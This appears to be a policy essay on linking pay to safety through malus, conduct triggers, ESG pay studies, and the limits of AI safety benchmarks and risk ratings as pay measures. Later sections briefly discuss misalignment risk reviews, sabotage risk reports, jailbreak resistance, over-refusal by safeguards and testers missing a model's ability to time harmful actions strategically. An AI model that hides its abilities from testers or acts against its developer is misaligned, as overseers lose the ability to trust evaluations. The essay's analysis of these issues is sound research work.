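AI developers could adopt malus more easily than most companies. Much of their employees' pay already comes as shares earned over several years, so developers would only need to add a safety condition. That condition could cancel some of the unearned shares of an employee who hid a dangerous test result. Developers would have to include it in new awards, since employees are unlikely to accept worse terms on old ones.

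### Do overrides backfire?

A gate gives people a reason to hide problems. If reporting a missed test costs the product lead a $60,000 bonus and hiding it costs nothing unless someone finds out, the lead may well keep quiet, and there is evidence that people under-report when their pay is at stake. One remedy is to penalize hiding a mistake much more heavily than making it. For example, a lead who reports the missed test within a week might lose $20,000, while one caught hiding it would lose the whole bonus and $100,000 of unearned shares. Hiding it would then cost more on average if the chance of discovery were above 12.5%.

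Companies also need sources of information other than the people who stand to lose money. Energy Safety recommended both stronger pay rules and a non-punitive reporting system for power companies in the same document. Its model is the reporting system NASA runs for the US aviation regulator. NASA staff follow up each report, remove the names and destroy the original. A company could likewise protect people who report hazards while cutting the pay of executives who ignored those hazards.

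Overrides can also unfairly punish bad luck while doing little to discourage carelessness. Suppose carelessness raises the yearly chance of a serious incident from 1% to 2%, and any incident cancels the lead's $60,000 bonus. Being careless then costs the lead only an extra $600 a year on average, which is far too little to discourage it. Yet a careful lead still has a 1% chance each year of losing the full $60,000 through bad luck.

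A trigger based on conduct avoids most of this. If the company cancels the bonus whenever someone skips a required test, and discovers 80% of such cases, skipping one costs $48,000 on average. A careful lead will almost never lose the bonus. But a conduct trigger covers only precautions that someone thought to require. Staff at Transocean could have completed every listed check and still lost the rig. Companies may therefore want a conduct trigger for most staff and an additional trigger based on harm for top executives, who are responsible for deciding which precautions to require.

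Staff may respond to an override by demanding a higher salary, and how much more they demand depends on the trigger. A careful lead with a 1% chance each year of losing $60,000 through bad luck would want at least $600 a year to make up for it, and somewhat more if they dislike risk. With a well-designed conduct trigger, both the chance and the fair compensation are close to zero. But staff who don't trust the board to apply the trigger fairly will assume a higher risk, and if they assume 10%, they would want at least $6,000 a year.

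Regulators try to block the most obvious ways around a pay cut. APRA considers it imprudent to follow a cut with a higher salary or extra benefits, and California requires strict limits on executives' guaranteed cash. Neither approach stops someone from negotiating better terms before they join.

Boards may also fail to act at all. Edison's directors have cut pay over a wildfire only twice, according to Pasadena Now's *Edison Executives Lose $2 Million in Bonuses Over Eaton Fire* (2026). Some executives lost their entire bonus after the 2018 Woolsey fire, a harsher cut than the one after the Eaton fire. Safety had a weight of only 10% in the 2018 plan and at least 50% in the 2025 plan, so a higher safety weight evidently doesn't guarantee a harsher cut.

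There is a case for using overrides rarely, since the board will seldom need to intervene if the ordinary safety score already changes pay enough. APRA tells firms that rely heavily on downward adjustments to look for the cause and consider giving non-financial measures more weight. The number of cuts alone therefore doesn't show whether a scheme works. A useful record would compare it with the number of serious failures.

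### Why is Britain loosening its rules?

While California's regulator asks for stricter rules, Britain has been relaxing its own. Until October 2025, large banks had to follow two sets of pay rules, one from the FCA and one from the PRA. The FCA then deleted most of its rules and now applies the PRA's as if they were its own. This removed duplication but did not weaken the override, because the FCA kept its guidance on it. The PRA made a more substantial change that month, when it cut the longest deferral period for senior bankers from eight years to four. It wanted to simplify the rules and help the UK compete with other financial centres.

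In July 2026 the FCA proposed larger changes for investment firms and fund managers, though not for banks. These firms would decide for themselves whether to defer bonuses, and malus and clawback would become optional, according to the law firm DWF's *FCA remuneration re-set* (2026). The special pay rules would apply to fewer staff, and the smallest investment firms would leave the regime. The FCA considers the present rules too complex and in some cases more burdensome than those for banks. It expects to finish the new rules in early 2027.

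DWF describes the change as simplification rather than deregulation, because firms would still have to show that their pay doesn't encourage excessive risk. But making malus optional would weaken protection. If Bénabou and Tirole are right about competition for talent, careful firms will find it harder to keep their pay terms once the common rule is gone.

The FCA's reasons are stronger for a small wealth manager than they would be for an AI developer. A small wealth manager can harm its clients but is unlikely to harm millions of strangers, and a complicated pay scheme is expensive to run for a firm of its size. A leading AI developer can easily afford the administration. Harm from its models may also take years to appear, so it has a greater need to defer pay for a long time. The British changes are still a warning that a pay rule can become so complicated that the regulator wants to remove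 it.

### A trigger for an AI developer

An AI developer could start by withholding the year's bonus from anyone who approves a model's release before a required evaluation is finished. This penalty depends on a decision rather than on luck, and the company's records will usually show whether someone approved a release early.

The terms need precise definitions. "Release" should mean the first time anyone outside the company can use the model, so that a team can't avoid the rule by calling an early launch a "preview". "Required" should refer to a list that the company fixed before the year began. An evaluation is "finished" when the people who ran it have delivered their complete results to those deciding on the launch. Partial results don't count, even if the testers ran out of time.

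Suppose the product lead refuses the safety team's request for six more weeks and launches in November. With the other scores on target, waiting would have reduced the revenue score from 100% to 60% and the lead's bonus from $60,000 to $48,000. If the early launch also adds $12,000 to the value of the lead's shares, the lead gains $24,000 by not waiting.

If the company discovers the breach with probability p and cancels the $60,000 bonus, the early launch still pays whenever

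$72,000 − p × $60,000 is greater than $48,000,

which means whenever p is below 40%. If the lead would also lose $100,000 of unearned shares, the early launch pays only when p is below 15%. A release is a public event and the evaluation has a date on it, so the real chance of discovery should be far higher than either figure. This is a great advantage over a trigger that depends on someone admitting to a mistake.

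By the same arithmetic, the trigger would have less influence on a founder such as Dario Amodei, whose existing stake in Anthropic is worth far more than any year's award. It could influence most of the people who prepare a launch, but not necessarily the person who makes the final decision.

Someone other than the launch team has to judge whether the condition was met. Directors on a safety committee could do it, using the evaluation team's records. They would also need a procedure for exceptions, for example when an urgent security fix requires a new version of the model. Without one, the company would have to delay the fix or break its own rule. The directors should approve any exception in writing before the release, because it is easy to find a good reason afterwards.

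### Who can change the trigger?

A company can shorten a list of required evaluations that it wrote itself. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if its models' capabilities far outstripped safety research, according to Semafor. The earlier policy required the company to stop training once a model reached a certain level, unless it could be certain that the AI would be safe. The new policy allows more flexible responses, and a board member wrote that the company was moving away from "tying [ourselves] to the mast".

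An executive said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead". This is a serious argument, because if a careful company stops and its rivals don't, the most advanced models will come from less careful companies. But competitors were always likely to press ahead, and the pledge was most valuable in that situation.

The pledge was about training, not pay. But if Anthropic had tied bonuses to it, changing the policy would also have removed the pay condition, without anyone having to vote on bonuses. The people who can rewrite a safety framework are often those whose pay would depend on it.

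A company can make this harder by tying each award to the framework in force on the day it grants the award, so that later changes apply only to later awards. But share awards last four years and some evaluations are out of date within one, so staff could end up running useless tests to protect their pay. The company could let staff replace an outdated test if someone with no financial interest in the launch, such as a trustee of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, agrees that the new test is at least as demanding.

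A pay condition should also be easier to keep than a promise to pause, because it doesn't stop the company from doing anything. If a rival is about to release a dangerous model and Anthropic's leaders believe they must release theirs first, they can do so and give up their awards for the year.

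## Does tying pay to safety change outcomes?

A safety condition on pay is only worth having if it changes how people behave. The cleanest test would be to give a safety bonus to a randomly chosen half of a large workforce and compare accidents in the two halves. An experiment in Chinese factories comes close, but it tested whether a bonus for speed makes people careless. Most other studies compare companies that chose their own pay schemes, so researchers have to separate the effect of a scheme from the company's reasons for choosing it.

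### Paying for speed in Chinese factories

*Testing the Theory of Multitasking* (Hong, Hossain and colleagues, 2015) studied 126 workers at five makers of clocks and electronics in Fujian province. The workers did simple jobs such as packing alarm devices. Managers counted each worker's output, but they inspected no more than 5% of the products and kept no record of who had made which, so workers who rushed could expect not to be caught.

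After a baseline period of a few hours, half the workers, chosen at random, received a letter offering a bonus for every unit above an hourly target. The other half received a letter that only encouraged them to work hard. The groups swapped about a day later. Meanwhile, the researchers' own inspectors secretly checked every product.

The bonus came to about 40% of base salary. Compared with the letter alone, it raised hourly output by 16.2% and the defect rate by an estimated 72.4%. Defects were still rare in the raw averages, at 1.2% of all possible mistakes with the letter and 1.6% with the bonus, and output rose even after subtracting them. That trade-off may be acceptable for a clock maker, but it would be a bad one in work where a single mistake can do more harm than all the extra output is worth.

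The averages combine two groups of workers with very different results. Those on a flat hourly wage raised their output by 29.0% and their defect rate by 97.0%. Those who already earned a piece rate (a fixed sum per unit) raised output by only 3.7%, with no statistically significant change in defects. The version Hong and colleagues published in 2018 reports the same split. They suggest the piece-rate workers were already close to their limit. But the factories had chosen the base wages, so the two groups may also have differed in other ways.

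Most researchers and testers at an AI developer are closer to the first group, since they earn a salary rather than a fee per model. If the result carries over, adding a launch bonus to a plain salary could do more damage than enlarging an existing bonus.

It also mattered that managers couldn't see the quality of the work. Hossain and List had earlier offered output bonuses in one of the same factories for tasks whose quality managers could observe, and found no loss of quality. In another experiment, an economics journal paid its referees to submit reports before the deadline. The referees' advice to the editor, who knew their names, stayed as good as before, but their anonymous reports to authors became slightly shorter. An AI developer might therefore protect safety work from a commercial bonus simply by making each team's testing visible to people whose opinion the team cares about.

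The encouraging letter alone raised output by 9.4% above the baseline, with no significant change in defects. Without a comparison group that received only the letter, the bonus would have appeared to raise output by 25.6% instead of 16.2%. A company that introduces a safety bonus also tells its staff that safety matters, so a simple before-and-after comparison would credit the bonus with any effect of that message.

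The experiment lasted only a few days per factory and covered minor tasks. It supports the theory that a commercial bonus draws effort away from care that nobody measures. It didn't test whether a bonus for care would bring that effort back.

### Earnings forecasts and injuries

Analysts' earnings forecasts give public companies another commercial target, one set by outsiders. eBay's shares fell 22% when it missed the forecast for the last quarter of 2004 by one cent, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (2017).

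Caskey and Ozel's *Earnings expectations and employee safety* (2017) matched earnings forecasts with US government records of workplace injuries and illnesses. The data cover 868 companies and contain 35,350 observations, each of one workplace in one year (MEC&F Expert Engineers, *Workplace Injuries Are More Common When Companies Face Earnings Pressure*, 2017). About one worker in 24 was injured at companies that just met or barely beat the forecast, compared with about one in 27 at other companies (OHS Insider, *New study finds efforts meet financial benchmarks may undermine safety*). After allowing for other differences, the injury rate was 5% to 15% higher in periods when a company met or just beat its forecast.

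Caskey and Ozel link the extra injuries to heavier workloads and unusual cuts in discretionary spending. Financial trouble is a less likely explanation, because companies that missed their forecasts had fewer injuries than those that narrowly met them. But managers who cut budgets to meet a forecast may also be careless in other ways, which could explain part of the difference.

The study measured pressure from forecasts, not pay schemes. But an executive who owns shares, or whose bonus depends on profit, has a personal reason to give in to it.

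Bradley, Mao and Zhang, in *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?*, found fewer injuries at companies that more analysts follow. This can be true alongside the first analyst study's result, despite the apparent contradiction, because that study was about what managers do when earnings are close to the forecast. The same analyst may ask about accidents on a conference call and also publish the earnings forecast that managers are tempted to meet by cutting the safety budget.

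### Why is cause so hard to establish?

Bradley and colleagues also found that companies with more analysts were more likely to put a safety clause in the chief executive's pay. A comparison of companies with and without such clauses would therefore tend to show fewer injuries at the companies that had them, even if the clauses had no effect.

The bias can also be in the opposite direction. In a sample of large US companies from 2004 to 2013, executives' pay was tied to social or environmental goals in 57% of the mining observations, compared with 11% of those in finance, insurance and property. Because mines have more accidents than banks, a crude comparison across industries would make such goals appear to increase accidents.

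Researchers can remove these lasting differences by following the same companies over time, but the timing of the change can still distort the results. Suppose a company averages four injuries per 100 workers, and luck moves the figure between three and five. If its board adopts a safety bonus after a year with five, the next year's figure will probably be closer to four, a fall of about 20%, even if the bonus does nothing. Boards do act after bad years, as Microsoft did after its breaches, and they often add money and new managers at the same time, which may well do more than the bonus.

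A company may also adopt a safety measure because its safety is already improving and its executives expect to earn the money.

A common remedy is to compare the change at companies that adopt safety pay with the change at companies that don't:

estimated effect = change at adopters − change at non-adopters.

If the injury rate falls from 5 to 4 at companies that tied pay to safety and from 4.4 to 4.2 at comparison companies, the estimated effect is −1 − (−0.2) = −0.8. Subtracting the comparison companies' change removes trends that affect everyone, such as safer machinery. It doesn't remove the recovery from an unlucky year unless the comparison companies had equally bad years and didn't change how they pay.

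Random assignment, as in Fujian, solves all these problems because chance decides who gets the bonus. The next best thing is an outside event, such as a new law, that changes pay at some companies but not others and affects the outcome only through pay, though few laws meet that last condition.

### Do companies pollute less when pay depends on it?

Flammer, Hong and Minor (2019), in *Corporate governance and the rise of integrating corporate social responsibility criteria*, used both a comparison over time and a change in the law. They searched the pay disclosures of S&P 500 companies from 2004 to 2013 (4,533 company-year observations) for goals on matters such as emissions, diversity, product safety and injuries. The share of companies with at least one such goal rose from 12% to 37% over the period.

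After a company adopted these goals, its toxic emissions were 8.7% lower than otherwise expected, and its market value relative to its assets was 3.1% higher. Among companies that disclosed the amount, the goals made up an average of only 4.2% of total pay, though that is more than three times the share of Satya Nadella's target pay tied to security. Emissions fell more where the goals made up a larger share of pay.

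The kind of goal made a difference. The ratings in the table count a company's good practices towards each group. An asterisk marks results statistically significant at the 5% level.

| Whom the goal concerned | Toxic emissions | Rating for environment and communities | Rating for employees and customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment and local communities | −12.9%* | +0.23* | +0.04 |
| Employees and customers | −3.9% | +0.02 | +0.14 |
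| Nobody in particular | −3.0% | +0.03 | +0.03 |

Flammer and colleagues had predicted this. Employees and customers have contracts with the company and can make themselves heard, so managers consider their interests anyway. People who live near a chemical plant have less power, so tying the chief executive's pay to a goal that benefits them makes more difference. The employee goals may still have had some effect, since the estimates are imprecise and the ratings are a crude measure of how a company treats its staff.

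To test whether pay caused the improvement, they used laws that Texas passed in 2006 and Nebraska in 2007. These laws let directors consider the interests of employees, communities and the environment as well as those of shareholders. Companies incorporated in the two states then became 14.4 percentage points more likely to adopt social or environmental goals in pay. Researchers call such an outside push an "instrument". In its simplest form, the method divides the law's effect on emissions by its effect on pay schemes:

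effect of the pay goals = effect of the law on emissions ÷ effect of the law on adoption.

The estimate was again 8.7%, which implies that the laws reduced emissions by only about 1.25% on average (0.144 × 8.7%). Any effect the laws had on emissions other than through pay goals is multiplied by about seven in the estimate (1 ÷ 0.144). If directors in Texas used their new freedom to install cleaner equipment, and this alone cut emissions by 0.5%, it would wrongly add about 3.5 percentage points to the estimated effect of pay goals. Flammer and colleagues concede that the laws may have affected the ratings directly, and the same objection seems just as strong for emissions. The evidence comes from only two states, yet the estimates match the ordinary ones almost exactly for every outcome, which is surprisingly close for a method that relies on so few companies.

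### The international evidence

Cohen, Kadach and colleagues (2023), in *Executive Compensation Tied to ESG Performance*, studied a much larger sample of 4,395 companies in 21 countries from 2011 to 2020. They compared each company with itself over time. Tying executives' pay to an ESG goal of any kind made no detectable difference to a company's carbon dioxide emissions. Goals specifically about carbon were associated with lower emissions, but only 172 companies had them. Overall ESG ratings from two of three rating firms improved. Cohen and colleagues warn that these results are "not statistically strong".

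The two studies differ less than their headline findings suggest. Both found lower emissions where the goal concerned the environment or carbon, and both found that other goals had little effect on emissions. They measured different kinds of pollution, and the later sample includes years in which these goals had become fashionable. Cohen and colleagues found that companies were more likely to adopt such goals after their competitors had done so or a large investor had spoken to them. A company that adopts a goal to please investors may put less effort into it than an early adopter did.

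The studies differ more on financial results. Flammer and colleagues report higher market value, while Cohen and colleagues found weak signs of lower share returns, mainly at companies with carbon goals, and no gain in profit. Their data on ratings and returns can't show whether the benefits arrive later. A board that adopts a safety measure shouldn't count on it to pay for itself within a year or two.

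The amounts were small. Among companies with ESG goals, a 1% fall in emissions was associated with a rise of about 0.05% in executives' cash pay, or $500 for an executive paid $1 million in cash. Companies that adopted ESG goals also tended to reduce the weight of their other non-financial measures rather than their financial ones, as Microsoft did when it added security.

An article in ProMarket argues that how a company changes its financial incentives matters as much as whether it adds ESG measures. Weaker financial incentives may leave managers freer to work on social and environmental goals, even when those are hard to measure. This fits Holmstrom and Milgrom's advice, but it also makes the other studies harder to interpret. If a company adds a green goal and weakens its profit bonus in the same year, it is hard to tell which change affected the results.

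Neither Flammer and colleagues nor Cohen and colleagues measured injuries, although 744 companies in the international sample had safety and security goals. Their results are therefore indirect evidence about tying pay to safety, even in mining and energy, where such goals are common.

### Formulas or judgement?

A board can tie an executive's pay to an exact target, which is an explicit scheme, or use its own judgement of how well the executive met a goal, which is an implicit one. *Implicit versus explicit contracting in executive compensation for environmental and social performance* (2024) reports that implicit schemes are ineffective for goals that are easy to measure. They do work for goals without a precise measure, such as engagement with local communities, and can do better than explicit schemes.

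This helps to explain why unspecified goals had no detectable effect on toxic emissions, which companies can measure. It also suggests that an AI developer could score safety in two parts, using a fixed formula for whether required tests happened before a launch and judgement for how well testers looked for dangers nobody had listed. Judgement has the drawbacks seen at Global Financial Services and Microsoft, so the board would have to explain its scores.

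### Are the targets too easy?

A goal changes behaviour only if executives could plausibly miss it. Badawi and Bartlett (2024), in *ESG Overperformance?*, collected the targets and results that S&P 500 companies disclosed in 2023. Executives missed all their financial targets 22% of the time. Only six of the 247 companies that disclosed results for ESG targets, or 2%, reported missing all of them.

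Badawi and Bartlett conclude that weak boards are a better explanation than exceptional performance for why executives did so well on these goals. They found no link between meeting the targets and better ESG scores, and shareholders were more likely to oppose the pay of executives who had such goals.

The gap between 22% and 2% may overstate the difference in difficulty, because an executive with more targets is less likely to miss all of them. If an executive misses each target half the time, independently of the others, the chance of missing every one is 25% with two targets and 3% with five. Companies that disclose their results may also differ from those that don't. ESG scores are also a poor guide to whether a particular goal, such as fewer injuries, led to any improvement.

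*ESG Incentives and Executives* (Kay, Kesner and Oglesby, 2022), from a pay consultancy, reported a different result. According to its critics' summary, executives were fairly successful with both financial and ESG goals, but somewhat less so with ESG ones. The two findings are compatible if ESG scores vary less. Suppose financial scores range from 0% to 200% and average 120%, while ESG scores range from 80% to 120% and average 100%. Executives would do worse on ESG goals on average but still almost never fail them completely. If so, the effective weight of ESG goals is far below their stated weight.

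Outsiders can rarely check how demanding a goal was. Bebchuk and Tallarita (2023), in *The Perils and Questionable Promise of ESG-Based Compensation*, examined chief executives' 2020 pay at 97 of the largest US companies. Slightly more than half used ESG measures. Only nine disclosed both a target and a result for any ESG measure, and only one, the power company Exelon, gave enough background to judge whether the result was good. Exelon published three years of targets and results for power outages and explained how they compared with those of other companies.

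Another power company, Duke Energy, set a target of 0.37 injuries per 100 employees, recorded 0.33, and told shareholders that the target matched the best tenth of its peers. But it didn't give the previous year's rate. If that had also been 0.33, executives could have beaten the target without making anyone safer. Similarly, finishing 18 of 20 reviews would be an achievement for a product lead if the team had finished ten the year before, but not if it had finished 19.

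Bebchuk and Tallarita fear that executives use ESG goals to raise their own pay. Cohen and colleagues found little sign of this in their international sample. Chief executives with ESG goals were not paid unusually well, and the goals were more common at companies whose boards had more independent directors. Bebchuk and Tallarita had already responded to similar findings by suggesting that boards worried about shareholders' opinion may use ESG goals to justify generous pay. Companies disclose too little to settle the dispute. Their disclosures also can't show that a goal has no effect when shareholders can't check it, because the executive may still know the target.

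### What carries over to AI companies?

The people most at risk from a dangerous model are more like a chemical plant's neighbours than its employees, because they have no contract with the developer and little influence over it. If Flammer and colleagues are right about why pay goals work, a goal that protects outsiders could add more than one that protects paying customers, whom the company already has reason to look after. The goal would have to specify the harm, because a bonus for "responsible AI" is about as vague as the unspecified goals that had no detectable effect.

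The Chinese experiment applies most directly to staff whose safety work is hard to see. A tester who checks a model's answers too quickly may miss a dangerous one, and nobody may notice for months. The main difference is that a tester may care more about preventing a cyberattack than a factory worker does about packing a clock properly, which would weaken the effect.

Emissions and injuries also happen often enough to count. How much data a study needs can be estimated with a standard formula. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two yearly rates, p₁ and p₂, at the 5% significance level, each group needs roughly

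n = 7.84 × [p₁ × (1 − p₁) + p₂ × (1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)².

If a safety bonus at manufacturers cut the share of workers injured each year by a tenth, from one in 27 to one in 30, detecting the effect would take about 39,000 workers in each group for one year. A few large manufacturers could employ that many. If each AI developer had a 2% chance per year of causing a serious incident, and a safety bonus halved it, a much larger effect than the manufacturers' bonus had, each group would still need about 2,300 company-years. With ten developers in each group, the study would take about 230 years.

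It is even harder to tell which pay schemes prevent the most serious harms, because those harms may not have happened yet, and without any cases there is nothing to compare. Past incidents may also be a poor guide to future ones, because AI models change much faster than mining machinery.

An AI developer can test whether pay changes the precautions its teams take. It could randomly choose half of its product teams to receive a bonus for thorough safety testing, and send the other half only a message about the importance of such testing. After six months, the groups would swap. Specialists who don't know which teams have the bonus could repeat a sample of the tests and count the problems each team missed. With a few hundred teams, this might give a useful answer within a year.

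Such a trial would have weaknesses. Teams talk to each other and share code, so a careful team may also make its neighbours' work safer, which would hide part of the effect. Better testing also reduces the danger only if the tests cover the right things and managers act on the results. Executives' pay would be much harder to study this way, because a company has few executives and their decisions affect every team.

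## Can test results on AI models be used to reward safety?

The proposed trial with product teams would pay people for testing thoroughly. A board might prefer to pay for test results, because the purpose of testing is a safer model. It could replace the count of finished reviews in the product lead's scorecard with the model's score on a safety test. The $12,000 for safety in the lead's $60,000 target bonus would then depend on that score.

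A measure should meet five conditions before pay depends on it:

- Staff can change the result through their own work.
- A better result means less danger in the real world.
- Staff can't easily improve the result without reducing the danger.
- The result doesn't improve just because the model has become more capable.
- The result arrives before the company pays the award, or while the company can still cancel it.

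Most of these conditions apply in any industry, but the one about capability matters far more in AI. A more capable model often does better on a safety test even when no one has worked on safety, whereas a clock factory doesn't have fewer injuries just because its clocks keep better time.

### Safety benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. It is cheap to run and gives a single number within days, so it fits well into a scorecard. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) examined whether safety benchmarks measure anything other than capability. The title is the paper's term for presenting capability gains as progress on safety.

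Each model's capability score is a weighted sum of its scores on 12 benchmarks of general ability, covering subjects such as mathematics and medicine. After the benchmarks were put on a common scale, a technique called principal component analysis found the weights that separate the models most. The resulting sum captured 70.8% of the variation between the 26 chat models in the study.

Finally, they ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and compared the two rankings using Spearman's correlation. With n models and no ties, this is

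correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) ÷ (n × (n² − 1)).

The correlation ranges from −100% for opposite rankings to 100% for identical ones. If two lists rank five models the same way except that the top two are swapped, the correlation is 1 − 6 × 2 ÷ 120, or 90%.

The table gives some of the results. A higher score means a safer model in every row.

| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
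|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | The model recognises everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | It avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Its answers match human preferences | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | It treats different groups alike in decisions such as loans | 33.2% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | It resists prompts designed to get around its safeguards | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | It doesn't just repeat the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
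| WMDP, biosecurity | It lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

General capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, so the safety benchmarks in the first three rows are about as closely tied to capability as an ordinary capability test is. Ren and colleagues found such a close tie in around half of the safety benchmarks they examined. They also warn that a low correlation with capability doesn't make a benchmark good, since a test that measures nothing in particular would also have a low correlation.

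These correlations compare different models, mostly from different developers. A team that changes only a model's safety training can still make real progress on a strongly correlated benchmark. But a bonus usually covers a year in which the company also makes its model more capable.

#### Paying for capability twice

Suppose a model's safety score S depends partly on its capability C and partly on everything else, D, which includes safety work that doesn't make the model more capable. If all three are on a common scale and r is the correlation between S and C, then

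S = r × C + √(1 − r²) × D.

(This treats a rank correlation as an ordinary correlation, which is good enough for an illustration.) Suppose also that the commercial score rises one for one with capability. With weights of 80% and 20%, the lead's bonus rises by 0.8 + 0.2 × r for each unit of capability, and by 0.2 × √(1 − r²) for each unit of D.

For a benchmark like ETHICS, with r = 0.82, the effective weights are 0.96 for capability and 0.11 for distinct safety work. Capability therefore earns more than eight times as much, although the stated weights differ only by a factor of four. Most of the money set aside for safety goes to people who make the model more capable, who are already paid for that through the commercial score. Even with equal stated weights, capability would earn more than three times as much as distinct safety work.

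A negative correlation lowers the reward for capability. With the sycophancy benchmark, a unit of capability earns the lead 0.67 instead of 0.8, because making the model more capable also tends to make it more sycophantic. The lead can avoid that loss by reducing sycophancy, which is what a safety measure should encourage.

A board could instead pay for the difference between a model's score and the score expected at its level of capability. If similar models average 80% and this one scores 84%, the lead gets credit for four points. This works only if there are similar models to compare with, and a leading developer's newest model may have few. Stanford's 2026 AI Index found that leading developers consistently report capability benchmarks but leave most safety benchmarks blank, according to *The perilous state of frontier AI*. Ren and colleagues are sceptical of such corrections because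 researchers in other areas have adopted and later dropped them.

A better formula can sometimes remove the problem. The Brier score, a common measure of whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy, had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy on a general-knowledge test. In a simple case with a single level of confidence, it equals

(accuracy − confidence)² + accuracy × (1 − accuracy),

and a lower number is better. A model that is 60% confident and right 60% of the time judges itself perfectly but scores 0.24. A model that is 80% confident and right 95% of the time judges itself worse, yet it gets a better score of 0.07. Paying only on a measure of the gap between accuracy and confidence would avoid this, and the one that Ren and colleagues tested had a correlation of just 20.1%.

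A benchmark that passes the capability test may still measure danger poorly, because it usually measures how often a model fails and not how much damage each failure could do. According to thezvi's *Claude Mythos*, Anthropic said in April 2026 that Claude Mythos could be both its best-aligned model so far and the one whose alignment failures were most dangerous. People give a more capable model more important work and supervise it less. If failures become half as common but each does four times the damage, the expected harm doubles while the benchmark score improves.

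### What does a low danger score mean?

A low score on a dangerous-capability evaluation can come from a safe model, a weak model or a weak test. A board might pay a bonus for low scores because these evaluations seem closer to real risk, but the bonus would not necessarily reward safety.

A bonus for low scores on hacking tests would have rewarded the Chinese developer Moonshot AI because its model Kimi K3 was relatively weak, even though it wasn't safe. The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the model together in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Kimi K3 trailed the leading US models by a wide margin on hacking tasks, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, but its safeguards didn't stop it from helping with attacks.

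The chance that a criminal gets useful help from a model is roughly the chance that the model can help multiplied by the chance that it agrees to. For example, a weak model that can do 10% of harmful tasks and never refuses gives useful help 10% of the time, while a strong model that can do 90% of them but agrees to only 2% of requests gives it 1.8% of the time. Ranking the two by capability score alone would wrongly rate the strong model as the greater risk.

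CTC Sentinel (2026), a journal on terrorism, also distinguishes whether a model has dangerous knowledge from whether it will share it. It reports that there appear to be no plans to systematically measure how leading models respond to requests for help with a terrorist attack.

Weak tests are harder to spot. Testers have to draw out everything a model can do, which may take many attempts and carefully chosen tools. In one test of whether Claude Opus 4.6 could time harmful actions strategically, testers missed enough of the model's ability to undermine Anthropic's confidence in the result, according to thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*. If low scores earned bonuses, testers would have a reason to stop early, and a board couldn't tell from the score alone whether they had tested for a day or a month.

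#### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers several ways its models could cause catastrophic harm. One is misalignment, in which a model acts against its developer's intentions. Anthropic raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low".

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that rating for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the rating was right, but mainly because Anthropic's models had limited capabilities, not because of its safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

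If a bonus had depended on a "low" rating, Anthropic would have paid it largely for something its own researchers were working to change. The safety staff would have received the bonus for a result they didn't cause, and might have lost it the next year through no fault of their own.

METR had reached similar conclusions before. In *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), it agreed that the risk was low, partly because the models' capabilities were limited. In May 2026, METR (2026) found Anthropic's evidence on the dangers of automated AI research insufficient, but accepted the low risk rating because other evidence showed the model wasn't capable enough.

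Risk ratings are also too coarse for a bonus scale. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), two of Anthropic's four risk categories got worse between February and August, but none rose above "low". A board that paid a full bonus whenever every rating was "low" or better would have paid it in both months.

The same blog post describes a gap in one of Anthropic's classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous requests. Anthropic failed to notice the gap for eleven months, then revised an earlier rating for chemical and biological risk because of it. An annual bonus based on the original rating could have been spent by then, so bonuses based on even careful assessments may need deferral and malus.

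### Measuring resistance to misuse

A board could tie pay to how well a model's safeguards hold up when testers try to get harmful help from it. Staff can influence this directly, and it doesn't simply rise with capability. In Ren and colleagues' data, more capable models tended to be less resistant to three kinds of jailbreak, with correlations between capability and resistance of −28% to −43%.

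The most obvious measure of safety, how often a model refuses harmful requests, would give full marks to a model that refuses everything. According to Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, Anthropic advised developers in November 2026 to measure wrongful refusals as well. For example, a model that declines every question about suicide fails to help a person in crisis. Anthropic also recommends testing long conversations, because a model that handles the first message well may respond unsafely by the fifth.

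In most areas, the commercial part of the scorecard already discourages wrongful refusals. In a reply to a critic that appears in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Dario Amodei says Anthropic's biology safeguards block so many harmless requests that biologists joke about them, and that competitors advertise their own models as more permissive. A product lead with a revenue target has a strong reason to loosen such safeguards, so the safety score should give most weight to harmful requests that get through. Requests about suicide are an exception because refusing them can itself do harm.

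#### A capability given up on purpose

Moonshot took another approach with Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model announced in October 2026. Anyone can download and run the model, so Moonshot can't easily monitor its use or repair its safeguards later. The company removed cyber-related material from the training data and practice tasks while keeping the model's general coding skills. The model scored 81.0% on Moonshot's hacking test, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without these measures, according to *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* in The Indian Express.

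Whether this deserves a bonus depends on which model the new one is compared with. The previous model scored only 33%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The new model is 48 points more dangerous than that, so a scorecard based on yearly change would pay nothing. But it is 9.5 points less dangerous than the unfiltered version, a reduction the staff achieved by filtering. The size of that achievement is also open to argument, because the same reduction can be described as about a tenth fewer successes or twice as many failures.

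Comparing a model with its unfiltered version is the fairest way to measure the effort, but the same company builds both, so staff could earn more by making the unfiltered one more dangerous. The comparison also ignores how dangerous the released model still is. A board could deal with both problems by paying for the reduction only if the final score is below a fixed limit. With a limit of 50%, Moonshot's filtering would have earned nothing. That may seem harsh, but the released model could still do most of what the unfiltered one could.

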